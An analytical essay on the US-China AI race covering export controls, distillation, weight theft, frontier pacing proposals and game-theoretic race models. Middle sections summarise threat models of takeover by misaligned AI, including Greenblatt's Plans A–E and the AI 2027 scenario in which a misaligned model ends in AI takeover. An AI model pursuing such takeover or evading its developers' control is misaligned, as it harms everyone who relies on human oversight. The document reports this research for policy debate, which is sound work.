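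Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes the historical version of the objection in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a reply to Anthropic. Ding has studied more than ten general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, and found that each took a long time to spread through an economy. Electricity changed armed forces over decades, mainly through communications, transport and logistics rather than spectacular weapons. Anthropic expects governments to field new AI capabilities within weeks, and Ding thinks it badly underestimates how much organizations have to change first. He mentions a team of three engineers at OpenAI who built a product without writing any code by hand. They had to redefine their own jobs and, for a time, spend every Friday cleaning up the AI's sloppy work, and an army would have far more to reorganize.

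But Ding argues that China has a "diffusion deficit", pointing out that Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate. He also finds that China's armed forces and civilian industry share technology and staff much less efficiently than America's do. This weighs against Anthropic's fear that China would win on adoption if its models were nearly equal to America's. Robots and cloud services are both imperfect proxies for the use of advanced AI, though, and they point in opposite directions.

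Anthropic's best answer is that AI, unlike electricity, can help to improve itself. No earlier technology in Ding's sample could do this. Some observers expect Chinese labs to make up for scarce chips with cleverer methods. Anthropic replies that the side with more chips will also find more of those methods, and that that side's lead will compound as models take over the research. Ding grants that recursive self-improvement might make AI different but says little about it, and he wrote before the acceleration that Amodei describes.

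I don't think either argument is decisive. Compounding was hard to see in the data through mid-2026, when the American lead in compute was large but the lead in capability was shrinking. Ding's history is a good guide to how long it takes to reorganize an army or an economy, but some uses of AI don't require reorganization. For example, a small team of hackers can use a new model the day it becomes available.

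The objection matters less for safety than for national power. A developer that wants time to repair a dangerous model needs a lead over rival developers, however slowly factories and armies adopt the technology. If adoption is as slow as Ding thinks, democracies could fall behind at the frontier for a while without losing much power, which weakens the case for racing.

### How the lead leaks

An advantage in chips compounds only if the leader keeps both the chips and the discoveries. Smuggling is the crudest way to lose them. Anthropic cites a case in which federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. It also cites reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on chips that American companies may not sell in China.

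Renting chips in Southeast Asia was easier because it was legal. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models that way, according to a Financial Times report that Anthropic cites. In November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule to close this route, which it describes as aligning remote access with the existing limits on shipping chips (BIS, 2026). *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that since November 19, data centers have needed a license to use advanced American chips to provide "significant" compute to companies that are headquartered in China or have a parent company there. Exporters also need a license to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the customer is American. The rule's effect will depend largely on enforcement,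 since a Chinese company could try to rent through a front company or split its work among many data centers.

Distillation lets rivals copy the results of research, but it doesn't give them chips. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation on an industrial scale, as The Next Web reported that month in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, according to a November Reuters report, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. They have a point, because developers everywhere distill models and the practice is not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Ding adds that it is odd for Anthropic to complain about copying when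 it paid $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had pirated books.

It is unclear how much distillation helps. In the Reuters report, an American official called it the main reason for the narrowing gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The delay of Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, is better evidence. Z.ai had planned to release the model in November 2026. It missed that date partly because American companies' safeguards against distillation had become more effective, according to a source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If distillation contributed little, making it harder should not have delayed the model.

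Stealing a model's weights would be worse than any of these. The thief would have the leader's model without training anything, and a 24-month lead in that model would vanish immediately. The thief would still need chips to run it on a large scale and to build its successor, so a compute lead would keep some of its value. Aschenbrenner's demand to lock down the labs follows from this risk. A plan for a developer to wait a year because it is two years ahead works only if nobody steals the model during that year.

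Developers can also give their weights away. Any American company that publishes a strong model makes it available to Chinese labs too. Chinese companies publish theirs more often, which doesn't reduce the American lead but does limit what a lead can achieve. If an American lab holds back a model because it is too good at hacking, and an open-weight model reaches the same level six months later, anyone can download the second model and remove its safeguards. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute warns of a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Fewer strong models may be published in future even without action from Washington, since Anthropic observes that Chinese labs have begun to keep their best models private.

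The last leak is chip sales that the US government allows. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip, which is older than its best chips but still powerful, to approved Chinese customers. In January 2026, the Commerce Department began reviewing license applications case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them. The November rule still requires licenses for advanced chips sold to China, and a government that wants the largest possible lead would grant few or none. The size of this leak depends on how many licenses Washington grants and how many chips Beijing lets its companies buy.

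### Do export controls speed up China's self-reliance?

The main argument against the controls is that they give China a reason to build its own chip industry, which no American rule could then restrict. Ding warns of this, and also that chip supply chains will shift to avoid future controls. Experts quoted in an AFP report, *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), agree that the latest restrictions add to Beijing's incentive, even as they reduce its access to chips in the short term.

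Anthropic answers that Beijing wanted self-reliance anyway, since it launched Made in China 2025 and a large state fund for chips years before the controls began. China has made little progress on the hardest steps in chipmaking, such as extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the smallest features on a chip, and it cannot mass-produce the fast memory that AI chips need. Anthropic also quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying American chips "huge, really huge" and denied that imports would slow China's efforts to make its own. If the executive is right, selling China more chips would help its labs now without making the country more dependent later.

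A shortage of chips can also push Chinese developers toward better methods. When GLM-5.5 was late, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it says matches models three to four times its size. This is the company's claim about its own product, but one would expect engineers with too few chips to make efficiency gains of this kind.

Both sides could be right over different periods. The controls reduce the compute that Chinese labs can use this year, but they probably also hasten the day when China no longer needs American chips. Ding says the balance depends on when AI starts to affect national power. If that happens within two or three years, a delay now matters a lot and a Chinese chip industry in the 2030s hardly matters. If it takes a decade or more, the United States will have used up its leverage too early. Amodei's position is consistent with his expectation that powerful AI will arrive soon, but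 it leaves the democracies worse off if he is wrong about the timing.

### How fast could the lead grow?

The November restrictions are the first real test of whether the United States can widen its lead by closing several leaks at once. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* says Chinese developers are under pressure from both the American government and their American rivals. The Business Times reports that GLM-5.5 could be delayed until 2027, and that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all its computing power abroad. Tencent has said that its next model will be late, and Alibaba expects its cloud business to grow more slowly until 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). Most of this is forecast, and some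 of it comes from anonymous sources, but four large companies describe the same problem.

If Chinese progress fell to half the American rate, a lead of six months at the end of 2026 would grow to 12 months by the end of 2027 and 18 months by the end of 2028, which is within Anthropic's range. For the lead to reach 24 months by then, Chinese progress would have to fall to a quarter of the American rate. Chinese companies may also find new ways around the rule, as they did with earlier rules.

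The calculation assumes that American developers keep up their present pace. If they slowed to three-quarters of that pace to work on safety, while Chinese developers continued at half the present American pace, the lead would grow only half as fast and would still be about a year at the end of 2028.

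## How would a lead be turned into safety?

A lead improves safety only if the leader uses it for safety work, and the rival catches up in the meantime. Aschenbrenner writes in Situational Awareness that every month of lead will matter for safety. He is probably right, but each month improves safety less than it seems to.

### What a six-month lead buys

Suppose the leader is *L* months ahead, measured in months of progress at the ordinary pace. The rival moves at speed *v* and the leader slows to speed *p*, where 1 is the ordinary pace. The gap shrinks by *v* − *p* every month, so the rival catches up after *L* / (*v* − *p*) months, or never if *p* is at least as large as *v*.

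If a leader is six months ahead, which is in the middle of current estimates, and its rival moves at the ordinary pace, the leader can stop completely for six months or run at half speed for 12 before the rival catches up. If the rival steals a model or a training method worth four months of progress, the lead falls to two months, and a full stop can last only that long. These numbers are an illustration, since nobody can measure either side's speed so exactly.

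If the leader slows to half speed, a six-month lead lasts 12 months, but it delays the danger by at most six months. The danger comes when somebody first builds a model that people cannot control, and both sides keep building stronger models during those 12 months. Suppose people lose control at a level 12 months of progress beyond the leader's best model. At the ordinary pace, the leader would reach that level in month 12. The rival would reach it in month 18, however slowly the leader goes.

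Amodei said in September 2026 that an extra year or two before that point could greatly reduce the risk. To take that time without falling behind a rival moving at the ordinary pace, the leader would need a lead of 12 to 24 months. The leader could also gain this time by slowing the rival. If export controls held the rival to half the ordinary pace, the leader could move at half pace too, reach the critical level in 24 months instead of 12, and stay ahead throughout.

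| Lead in months | Rival's speed | Leader's speed | Months until the rival draws level | Extra months before anyone reaches the critical level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 1 | ½ | 12 | 6 |
| 2, after a theft worth 4 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 18 | 1 | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| 6 | ½ | 0 | 12 | 24 |
| 6 | ½ | ½ | Never | 12 |

With the critical level this far away, a leader that stops gains more from halving its rival's speed than from tripling its own lead. The rival would still overtake it after a year and reach the critical level first. But the comparison is a good reason for people who care mainly about safety to support export controls.

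In reality neither speed stays constant, and the rival's depends partly on the leader's. Chinese labs that learn from American models have less to copy when American labs slow down, so the lead lasts longer than the formula suggests. *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, which summarizes a plan for a safety-minded AI company, describes the extreme case, in which a rival advances mostly through leaked models and methods, so slowing down early is "basically free". But once AI does most of the research (recursive self-improvement), a rival that draws level may pull far ahead within weeks, so using up the last two months of a lead is much riskier than using up the first two.

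A country's lead also differs from a company's. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's observation, from his November essay, that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company two months ahead of its nearest American competitor can stop for only two months before it loses first place, however far behind China is. American companies can use the national lead for safety only if they slow down together.

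### One lead, two jobs

Under race-then-restrain, the same lead is supposed to give developers time for safety work and their government strength in negotiations. Anthropic expects safety talks with China to go best from a large lead, and Aschenbrenner would offer a deal only once an American victory was clear. But every month of the lead that developers use for safety work leaves their government with a smaller lead to negotiate from.

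Suppose a dangerous model needs ten months of repairs, and the United States wants to be a year ahead when it negotiates with Beijing. It would then need a 22-month lead, near the top of the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic thinks it could lock in. With a lead of only 12 months, making the repairs first would mean negotiating while the lead shrank, which would give Beijing a reason to stall; negotiating first would mean delaying the repairs until the talks ended.

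The conflict is less severe if the two jobs rely on different advantages. A developer that stops training new models gives up part of its capability lead but keeps its chips, so Washington can still tell Beijing that American labs will pull ahead again if there is no deal. This is the best answer to the problem, and a reason to prioritize a lead in compute over a lead in models. But if the labs stopped because they could not control their models, resuming at full speed would endanger the United States as well, and Beijing might not believe the threat.

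Slowing down might also help the negotiations. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious. The United States would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown, as Lifland (2026) explains in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. It would resume only if that failed and Beijing seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it could without losing. In this plan, the lead given up by pausing is not wasted, because the pause earns trust. It is hard to say in advance whether Beijing would read a pause as good faith or as weakness.

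### Plans graded by the time available

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt sorts plans for avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI according to how much political will each requires and how much time it provides. A fifth plan, E, is for a world where hardly anyone tries to prevent a takeover.

| Plan | Who acts | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
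| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | 10 years |
| B | The US government, which secures a lead for the purpose | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading AI company, which spends its own lead | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company, with limited compute | No fixed period |
| E | Almost nobody | None |

Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E. These are one person's judgments, but the range shows how much he thinks time and effort matter. In his terms, race-then-restrain is an attempt to move from Plan C, which the present lead allows, to Plan B. Amodei's extra year or two falls within Plan B.

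The *ai2040* roadmap works out Plan C in more detail. It assumes that a responsible company leads by one to 12 months and would accept a delay of several months to reduce the risk of a takeover. By default, the company would keep building stronger models until they could automate both AI research and safety research, and only then pause. It would use most of its lead to make those models trustworthy, then hand them the job of developing their successors. It would save some of the lead because the AI systems would also need time to proceed carefully.

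Pausing late has an advantage because stronger models can do more safety research in a month. If AI makes the work three times as fast, a six-month pause produces as much as 18 months would today. But the company has to build quite dangerous models before it stops, and then trust much of the safety research to systems whose own alignment is in doubt. *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* therefore allows for an earlier pause if methods of controlling the models start to fail, or if the company has an unusually large lead. An extra year also matters because a company with more time doesn't have to save all of it for the end.

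One variant, "China match", suits a situation in which American companies cooperate but have poor security. They would develop AI only as fast as China would by default. They might never stop completely, but they would give up much of the lead they could have had.

According to the roadmap, a takeover by misaligned AI is "arguably the most likely outcome" of Plan C, even if a careful company is ahead. Anyone who expects to use a lead of several months has reason to take this seriously, because it comes from people who tried to find the best way to use one.

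*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published with colleagues in 2025, tells a similar story as fiction. According to the reading notes *CAIAC Papers Week 3* (2025), AI takes over all coding early in 2027 and China steals the weights of a frontier model. Later that year the leading American company finds signs that its newest model is misaligned, and the story splits into two endings. In the race ending, the company carries on, and AI eventually takes over. In the slowdown ending, it shuts the model down, goes back to an older one and builds successors whose reasoning people can follow. The US government moves most of the other American companies' computing power to the leader, so the country keeps its lead despite the slowdown.

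A story cannot show that this would work, but it does show what using a short lead might require. In the scenario, the leader has time to repair its AI because Washington takes chips from its competitors, a step that no current version of race-then-restrain proposes. The AI Futures Project, whose researchers wrote the scenario, later proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040 by slowing research, making labs more transparent and spreading power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (July 2026).

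Much of the disagreement is about how long alignment will take. Amodei thinks a year or two could make a great difference. Lifland thinks many years of slowdown are necessary to make the risk very small, even if AI speeds up the safety research, and that the American lead is nowhere near that long. If he is right, even a 24-month lead would be too short, and the fourth premise would fail even if democracies won everything Anthropic hopes for. Neither derives his figure from data, and it is hard to see how anyone could yet. But a plan that depends on a lead should include an estimate of how much time safety needs, and most versions don't.

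### Pacing before the lead is won

In his autumn 2026 essays, Amodei no longer makes restraint wait for a larger lead. Amodei proposed three steps in September:

1. Frontier companies give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they can check safety practices and report incidents. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in a similar way.
2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law gets in the way.
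3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

The steps do not have to come strictly in that order. Amodei writes in the second essay that Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and had begun working with embedded evaluators by November.

This departs from race-then-restrain because democracies don't have to secure a lead before restraint begins. Their lead only limits how much they can slow down. Restraint starts now, which also solves the problem of having no trigger for it.

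The racing half of the plan is almost unchanged, however. In July 2026 Anthropic was still urging Washington to extend the lead through tighter export controls, according to *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026). The September essay repeats the company's requests on chips, smuggling and foreign data centers. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports Chinese commentators' objection that Amodei wants both cooperation and containment, which is a fair description of the plan. In November Amodei repeated that the United States should seek coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls".

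The combination makes sense arithmetically, because an extra year isn't possible unless the rival slows down too. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". American companies could keep their relative positions if they all slowed by the same amount. But the national lead would survive only if Chinese labs moved no faster than the paced American ones, and Amodei is relying on export controls to ensure this.

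American companies would also have to agree on what pacing means. It could mean limiting what models can do, how much compute companies devote to research, or how they divide resources between selling current models and building new ones. In Leicht and Singer's *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026), Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, notes that the industry had barely discussed Amodei's proposals by mid-September. The companies would then need a way to check compliance, and the government would have to remove legal barriers to coordination and bind the companies that refused to join. Leicht warns that if even one major developer refuses, the risk remains almost as high. As of mid-September, President Trump had shown no interest in pacing, and some people thought he could use antitrust law to stop companies from coordinating.

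Without such rules, Anthropic's restraint still depends partly on its competitors. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, says the company asks everyone to slow down but refuses to stop alone unless it thinks disaster is inevitable. He defends this position with rough numbers, arguing that stopping alone is a bad bet if AI has an 80 percent chance of going well when Anthropic builds it quickly and only a 60 percent chance when somebody else does.

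The reasoning is valid, but every company can apply it to itself. If three companies each believe they are the most careful, all three will keep going, and at least two will be wrong. That is a strong argument for binding rules, which Amodei also wants. He does write that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, a promise that doesn't depend on who is ahead.

### What did Anthropic's delay buy?

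On November 30, Amodei revealed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The company wanted the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision, and he called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

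By his own figures it is, since a six-week delay is 12 to 23 percent of a lead of six to 12 months. But Lifland reports that the median estimate from the AI Futures Project's model is that this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although he thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. The estimate is so low because Anthropic did not stop the rest of its research. Its staff and existing AI models could keep finding better methods, which would go into the delayed AI model.

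Lifland expects more from waiting periods, during which a company may not use a new model to help build stronger ones. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day waiting period. If it kept this up throughout the period when AI automates its own development, the forecasting model puts full automation of AI research about two weeks later and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Amodei suggests that the law should require 60 to 90 days. Lifland's group estimates that such a rule would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months, generously assuming that it started in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model. A waiting period probably does more than a one-time delay because it recurs with each new model and keeps that model from speeding up work on the next.

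These estimates come from a model with wide uncertainty, but even the strictest measure would provide well under a year. Only several such measures together, or a much longer waiting period, would provide the time that Amodei says would greatly reduce the risk.

Delaying dangerous capabilities was only part of the purpose, however. If the six weeks of security work prevented a theft that would have given a rival four months of progress, Anthropic would keep more of its lead than it gave up. If the delay shortened that lead by the full six weeks, the work would have to lower the chance of such a theft by about 35 percentage points to make up for it, which is a lot to expect from six weeks' work. If the delay shortened the lead by only three days, a reduction of two or three points would be enough. The finding that the delay barely slowed Anthropic down therefore also makes the delay easier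 to justify.

Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished a round of pretraining and had other uses for its chips anyway. Outsiders cannot easily tell, but embedded evaluators could, which is a good argument for making them the first step.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that this kind of caution is enough. He agrees with much of Amodei's proposed legislation, but thinks Amodei gives no argument for his claim that good practices and moderate caution can make the risks very small. He considers even the best practices that Anthropic encourages other companies to copy "woefully inadequate", and thinks Anthropic also encourages those companies to race by trying to stay ahead.

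### Is pacing a gift to China?

Many critics of pacing have the opposite worry. Leavy sees two ways for a country to win the AI race: it can provide the open-weight models that everyone else builds on, or it can reach superintelligence first. He thinks Amodei's plan threatens both. Amodei wants inspections, tests before release, and an owner who can withdraw a model if something goes wrong, but nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. China already leads in open-weight models, and users downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models three billion times in six months.

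Leavy is right that strict rules would discourage American companies from publishing their strongest models, and China could gain influence in developing countries as a result. Whether the extra safety justifies these effects depends on the model. His other claim, that a slower America would lose the race to superintelligence, matters more for the strategy of winning the race first and restraining AI afterwards.

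The most detailed reply comes from the research organization Forethought. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) assumes that pacing is good for safety and examines only its effect on American security. Labs might, for example, cap the compute they use for research while continuing to deploy AI. He concludes that American security could withstand this because the country's lead of several years in compute matters more than its models' lead of a few months.

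Parrack estimates that the United States has nine times as much AI compute as China. The leading American lab has only about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, presumably because more American companies share the total. Parrack also estimates that this would make the American lab's research about 1.9 times as fast if both labs had equally capable AI. The speedup is smaller than the compute advantage because researchers cannot do everything in parallel. Some experiments have to wait for the results of others, and separate teams will sometimes pursue the same idea. The estimate is close to the square root of 3.5, and if research speed grows with the square root of compute, a lab needs four times the compute to double its speed.

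If the estimate is right, the American lab could slow to a little over half its full speed and still keep up with the Chinese one. That would take about 29 percent of its current compute, leaving the rest for safety, security and customers. If it instead spent 57 percent on research, twice as much compute as the Chinese lab spends, it would work about 1.4 times as fast as that lab and extend its lead while pacing. In either case, the leader's speed *p* in the formula would be at least as high as the rival's *v*, so the rival would never catch up.

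Parrack adds that the United States would keep an advantage even if it lost its entire lead in model quality. With equally good models and nine times the compute, it could run nine times as many AI workers in its economy and armed forces, enough to set several defenders against every Chinese attacker. If China put half its compute into research and one American lab matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much compute as China left for everything else. If three American labs each matched it, the ratio would still be 15 to 1.

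Parrack also argues that pacing might not slow a developer down overall. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months, and a steadier developer might avoid such setbacks and finish ahead. Pacing would also give labs time to improve their security. He cites a 2024 RAND report as evidence that labs are not on course to withstand attacks by a hostile state, and he calls the American lead "functionally illusory" as long as China can catch up by copying or stealing.

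Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* supports the main point with a different argument. It argues that a model's quality depends mostly on the compute behind it, since clever methods found in one country soon reach the other. It predicts that China will be strongest in applying AI, and Parrack's kind of pacing would leave American companies free to compete in that area.

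The main problem with Parrack's argument is that it does not fit recent history well. A lab working 1.9 times as fast as its rival would gain more than five months on it in half a year, yet the American lead shrank in the first half of 2026. Parrack could answer that copying hid the effect, and that compute speeds up research more as AI does more of the work. Both are plausible, and Chinese labs' trouble since November supports the point about copying. But these answers make the 1.9 figure a forecast, and slowing down by half based on a forecast alone would be unwise.

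Parrack himself lists three ways in which the compute advantage could fail.

**China might pool its compute when the United States can't.** If Beijing merged the chips of three equal labs into one project, the leading American lab's compute advantage would fall from 3.5 times to about 1.2 times, and its research would be only 8 percent faster than the Chinese project's. The American lab could then barely slow down without losing ground. American companies could pool their chips too, as they do under government orders in *AI 2027*, but in reality they would face antitrust law and legal disputes with each other.

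**Export controls might fail while the United States is slowing down.** The nine-to-one ratio will last only as long as the controls that protect it. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimates that China could make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s if enforcement stays mediocre, and not until the late 2030s if Washington enforces the rules strictly and extends them to key equipment and components. Either date leaves room for a slowdown of a year or two in the late 2020s, though smuggling or a political decision to sell more chips could narrow the gap much sooner. In his second essay, Amodei asks Congress for three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment, which Mowshowitz also supports. Such laws are close to a precondition for this kind of pacing.

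**The United States might lose its lead by overestimating it.** Estimates of the present gap range from about four to eight months. If American labs believed they were eight months ahead when they were really four, a six-month stop would leave them two months behind. At 1.9 times the Chinese pace, they could catch up in a little over two months. But that calculation assumes both sides have equally capable AI. If China's labs had used their two-month lead to build a model that greatly accelerated their research, the extra American chips might no longer be enough to catch them.

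## What do formal models of technology races say about leads?

A simple calculation of how long the leader can slow down before its rival catches up treats the rival's speed as fixed. In a real race, the rival chooses its speed and level of care, partly by watching the leader, and formal models include these choices. Researchers solve the models for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no side could do better by changing only its own. The results show which assumptions the case for racing first depends on, but they cannot predict what Washington and Beijing will do.

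### How a lead buys safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. The model has these parts:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, which is how fast it could go without precautions. It lies between 0 and a maximum, *µ*.
- *s* is the level of safety that a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution).
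- *c* − *s* is the team's score, since safety costs speed. The team with the highest score builds its AI first.
- The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds a rival's success. At 0 it does not care who wins. At 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.
- Δ is the lead, the difference in capability between the top two teams.

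A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. With a lead of 1, the leader could take every precaution and still tie with a follower that took none.

Suppose all teams know one another's capabilities and the leader chooses safety *s*. If the follower lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between teams. Because the follower starts with Δ less capability, it can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about *s* − Δ. It stays behind as long as *s* − Δ is no more than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without being overtaken, so it chooses the paper's result, *s* = Δ/*e*, or full safety if the lead Δ is at least as large as the enmity *e*.

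One can picture the teams reaching this outcome in small steps. Both start with every precaution, then the follower drops a few to get ahead and the leader drops a few to stay ahead. They stop dropping precautions when the follower would rather lose to a fairly careful leader than win recklessly.

| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety (*s*) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 50 percent |
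| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.125 | 87.5 percent |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 50 percent |

In the last row, the follower gets 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1, if it lets the leader win. If it overtakes, its own safety has to be just under 0.1, so it gets no more than 0.1.

The model supports race-then-restrain in one respect, because a larger lead makes the leader safer at either level of enmity. But the lead needed for a given level of safety rises in proportion to enmity, so a lead of 0.4 between bitter enemies (enmity 0.8) is no safer than a lead of 0.1 between mild rivals (enmity 0.2). If the United States tripled its lead from 0.1 to 0.3 by methods that raised enmity from 0.2 to 0.8, the chance of disaster would rise from 50 to 62.5 percent.

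Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but their derivation uses only the follower's. If the United States leads, its level of safety therefore depends on how much Beijing would mind an American success, not on how much Washington would mind a Chinese one. Aschenbrenner's promise of noninterference would lower Beijing's enmity, while Amodei's entente, which ties AI's benefits to promoting democracy, would probably raise it.

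If full precautions take ten months and the leader is six months ahead, the lead is 0.6 in the model's units. At maximum enmity, the leader can complete only six-tenths of the precautions, but when enmity is 0.6 or lower, it can complete all of them, even though they take longer than its lead. This is because the follower could overtake only by skipping most of its own precautions, and it would rather lose to a safe leader. The simple arithmetic of leads excludes this possibility because it relies on the assumption that the follower always keeps going.

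### More teams and more information

To find the average risk, the paper draws each team's capability at random between 0 and *µ*. A high *µ* means that skill matters more than risk-taking, which always makes the race safer. With *µ* = 2 and maximum enmity, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0 | 60 percent |
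| Only its own | 33 percent | 67 percent |
| Everyone's | 42 percent | 67 percent |

More teams usually mean more danger, because the best two are likely to be closer in capability. The exception is when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, because then only weak teams take large risks, and with many teams the winner is seldom weak. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* reaches a similar result with firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same resources among more firms shifts them toward speed, and in a large enough market firms race even though they expect reaching the goal to leave them worse off. This matters for a plan in which several American companies share the national lead.

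More surprisingly, the race is usually most dangerous when every team knows everyone's position. A team that knows it is neck and neck can see that a small cut in safety will decide the race, while a team that knows nothing about its position weighs the same cut against an average chance of winning. With low enmity and a low *µ*, however, knowing everyone's position can be safer than each team knowing only its own.

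On this account, government testers could do harm by publishing the gap between American and Chinese models. But teams in this model choose only once, so they can use information to cut corners but not to reward a rival's restraint later. The finding is therefore a weak argument against transparency between rivals who interact repeatedly.

### The frustrated follower

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the follower never overtakes the leader. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), gives the follower a chance to gamble. In its model, each of two states can reach three levels of knowledge about a risky technology. In each period a state may wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version raises the chance of both winning and disaster. Knowledge advances by chance,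 so the follower may catch up. A state at the third level can deploy without risk. A disaster gives both states a payoff of −1. Losing gives a payoff of −*e*, where *e* is less than 1, and winning gives a payoff of 0.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that whether a gap is safer than a tie depends on the follower. If hostility is moderate or the follower's technology is poor, it waits until it has caught up, and the gap is safer. If hostility is high and its technology gives it a real chance, it deploys early despite the risk, and the world becomes safer when it catches up. In one of the paper's examples, a follower that deploys the best version it has faces an 11 percent risk of disaster. Once it has caught up, it can deploy an equally powerful version with a 1 percent risk, because it understands the technology better.

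Gradually lengthening a lead could increase the danger before reducing it. A follower that is hopelessly far behind gives up, but one that is behind and still capable may be more dangerous than an equal. Chinese labs look more like the second kind, since they are only months behind and build strong models. Anthropic's proposed lead of 12 to 24 months might make it pointless for the follower to gamble on catching up, or it might only make the follower desperate. The model cannot settle this, because its levels of knowledge do not correspond to months. Stafford and colleagues think that helping the follower catch up or helping the leader pull further ahead could each reduce the danger in some cases, but that reducing enmity may work better than either.

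Theft can also make a race either safer or more dangerous. If a hostile follower catches up with the leader through theft, both states may become more careful. But theft can also make a follower competitive when it otherwise had no chance, and a leader that expects to lose its secrets has a reason to use its advantage quickly, before it understands the risks.

Safety improvements can also backfire. In an example with fairly low enmity (0.3), both states avoid the most powerful version of the technology when each use carries a risk of disaster above about 20 percent, and both always use it when the risk is below about 17 percent. A safety advance that cut the risk from 21 to 16 percent would make a disaster more likely, because states would start taking a risk they had previously avoided. A much larger improvement would still help. At high enmity, even modest improvements are more likely to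 help, because states are already using their most dangerous technology. So if relations between Washington and Beijing are as bad as advocates of racing believe, safety research is less likely to backfire in this way.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

Katzke and Futerman set aside the details of the race and ask what kind of game the two states are playing. The tables below show the two possibilities, with the American payoff first in each cell.

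**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | China restrains itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains itself** | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| **United States races** | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

**Trust dilemma**

| | China restrains itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains itself** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **United States races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

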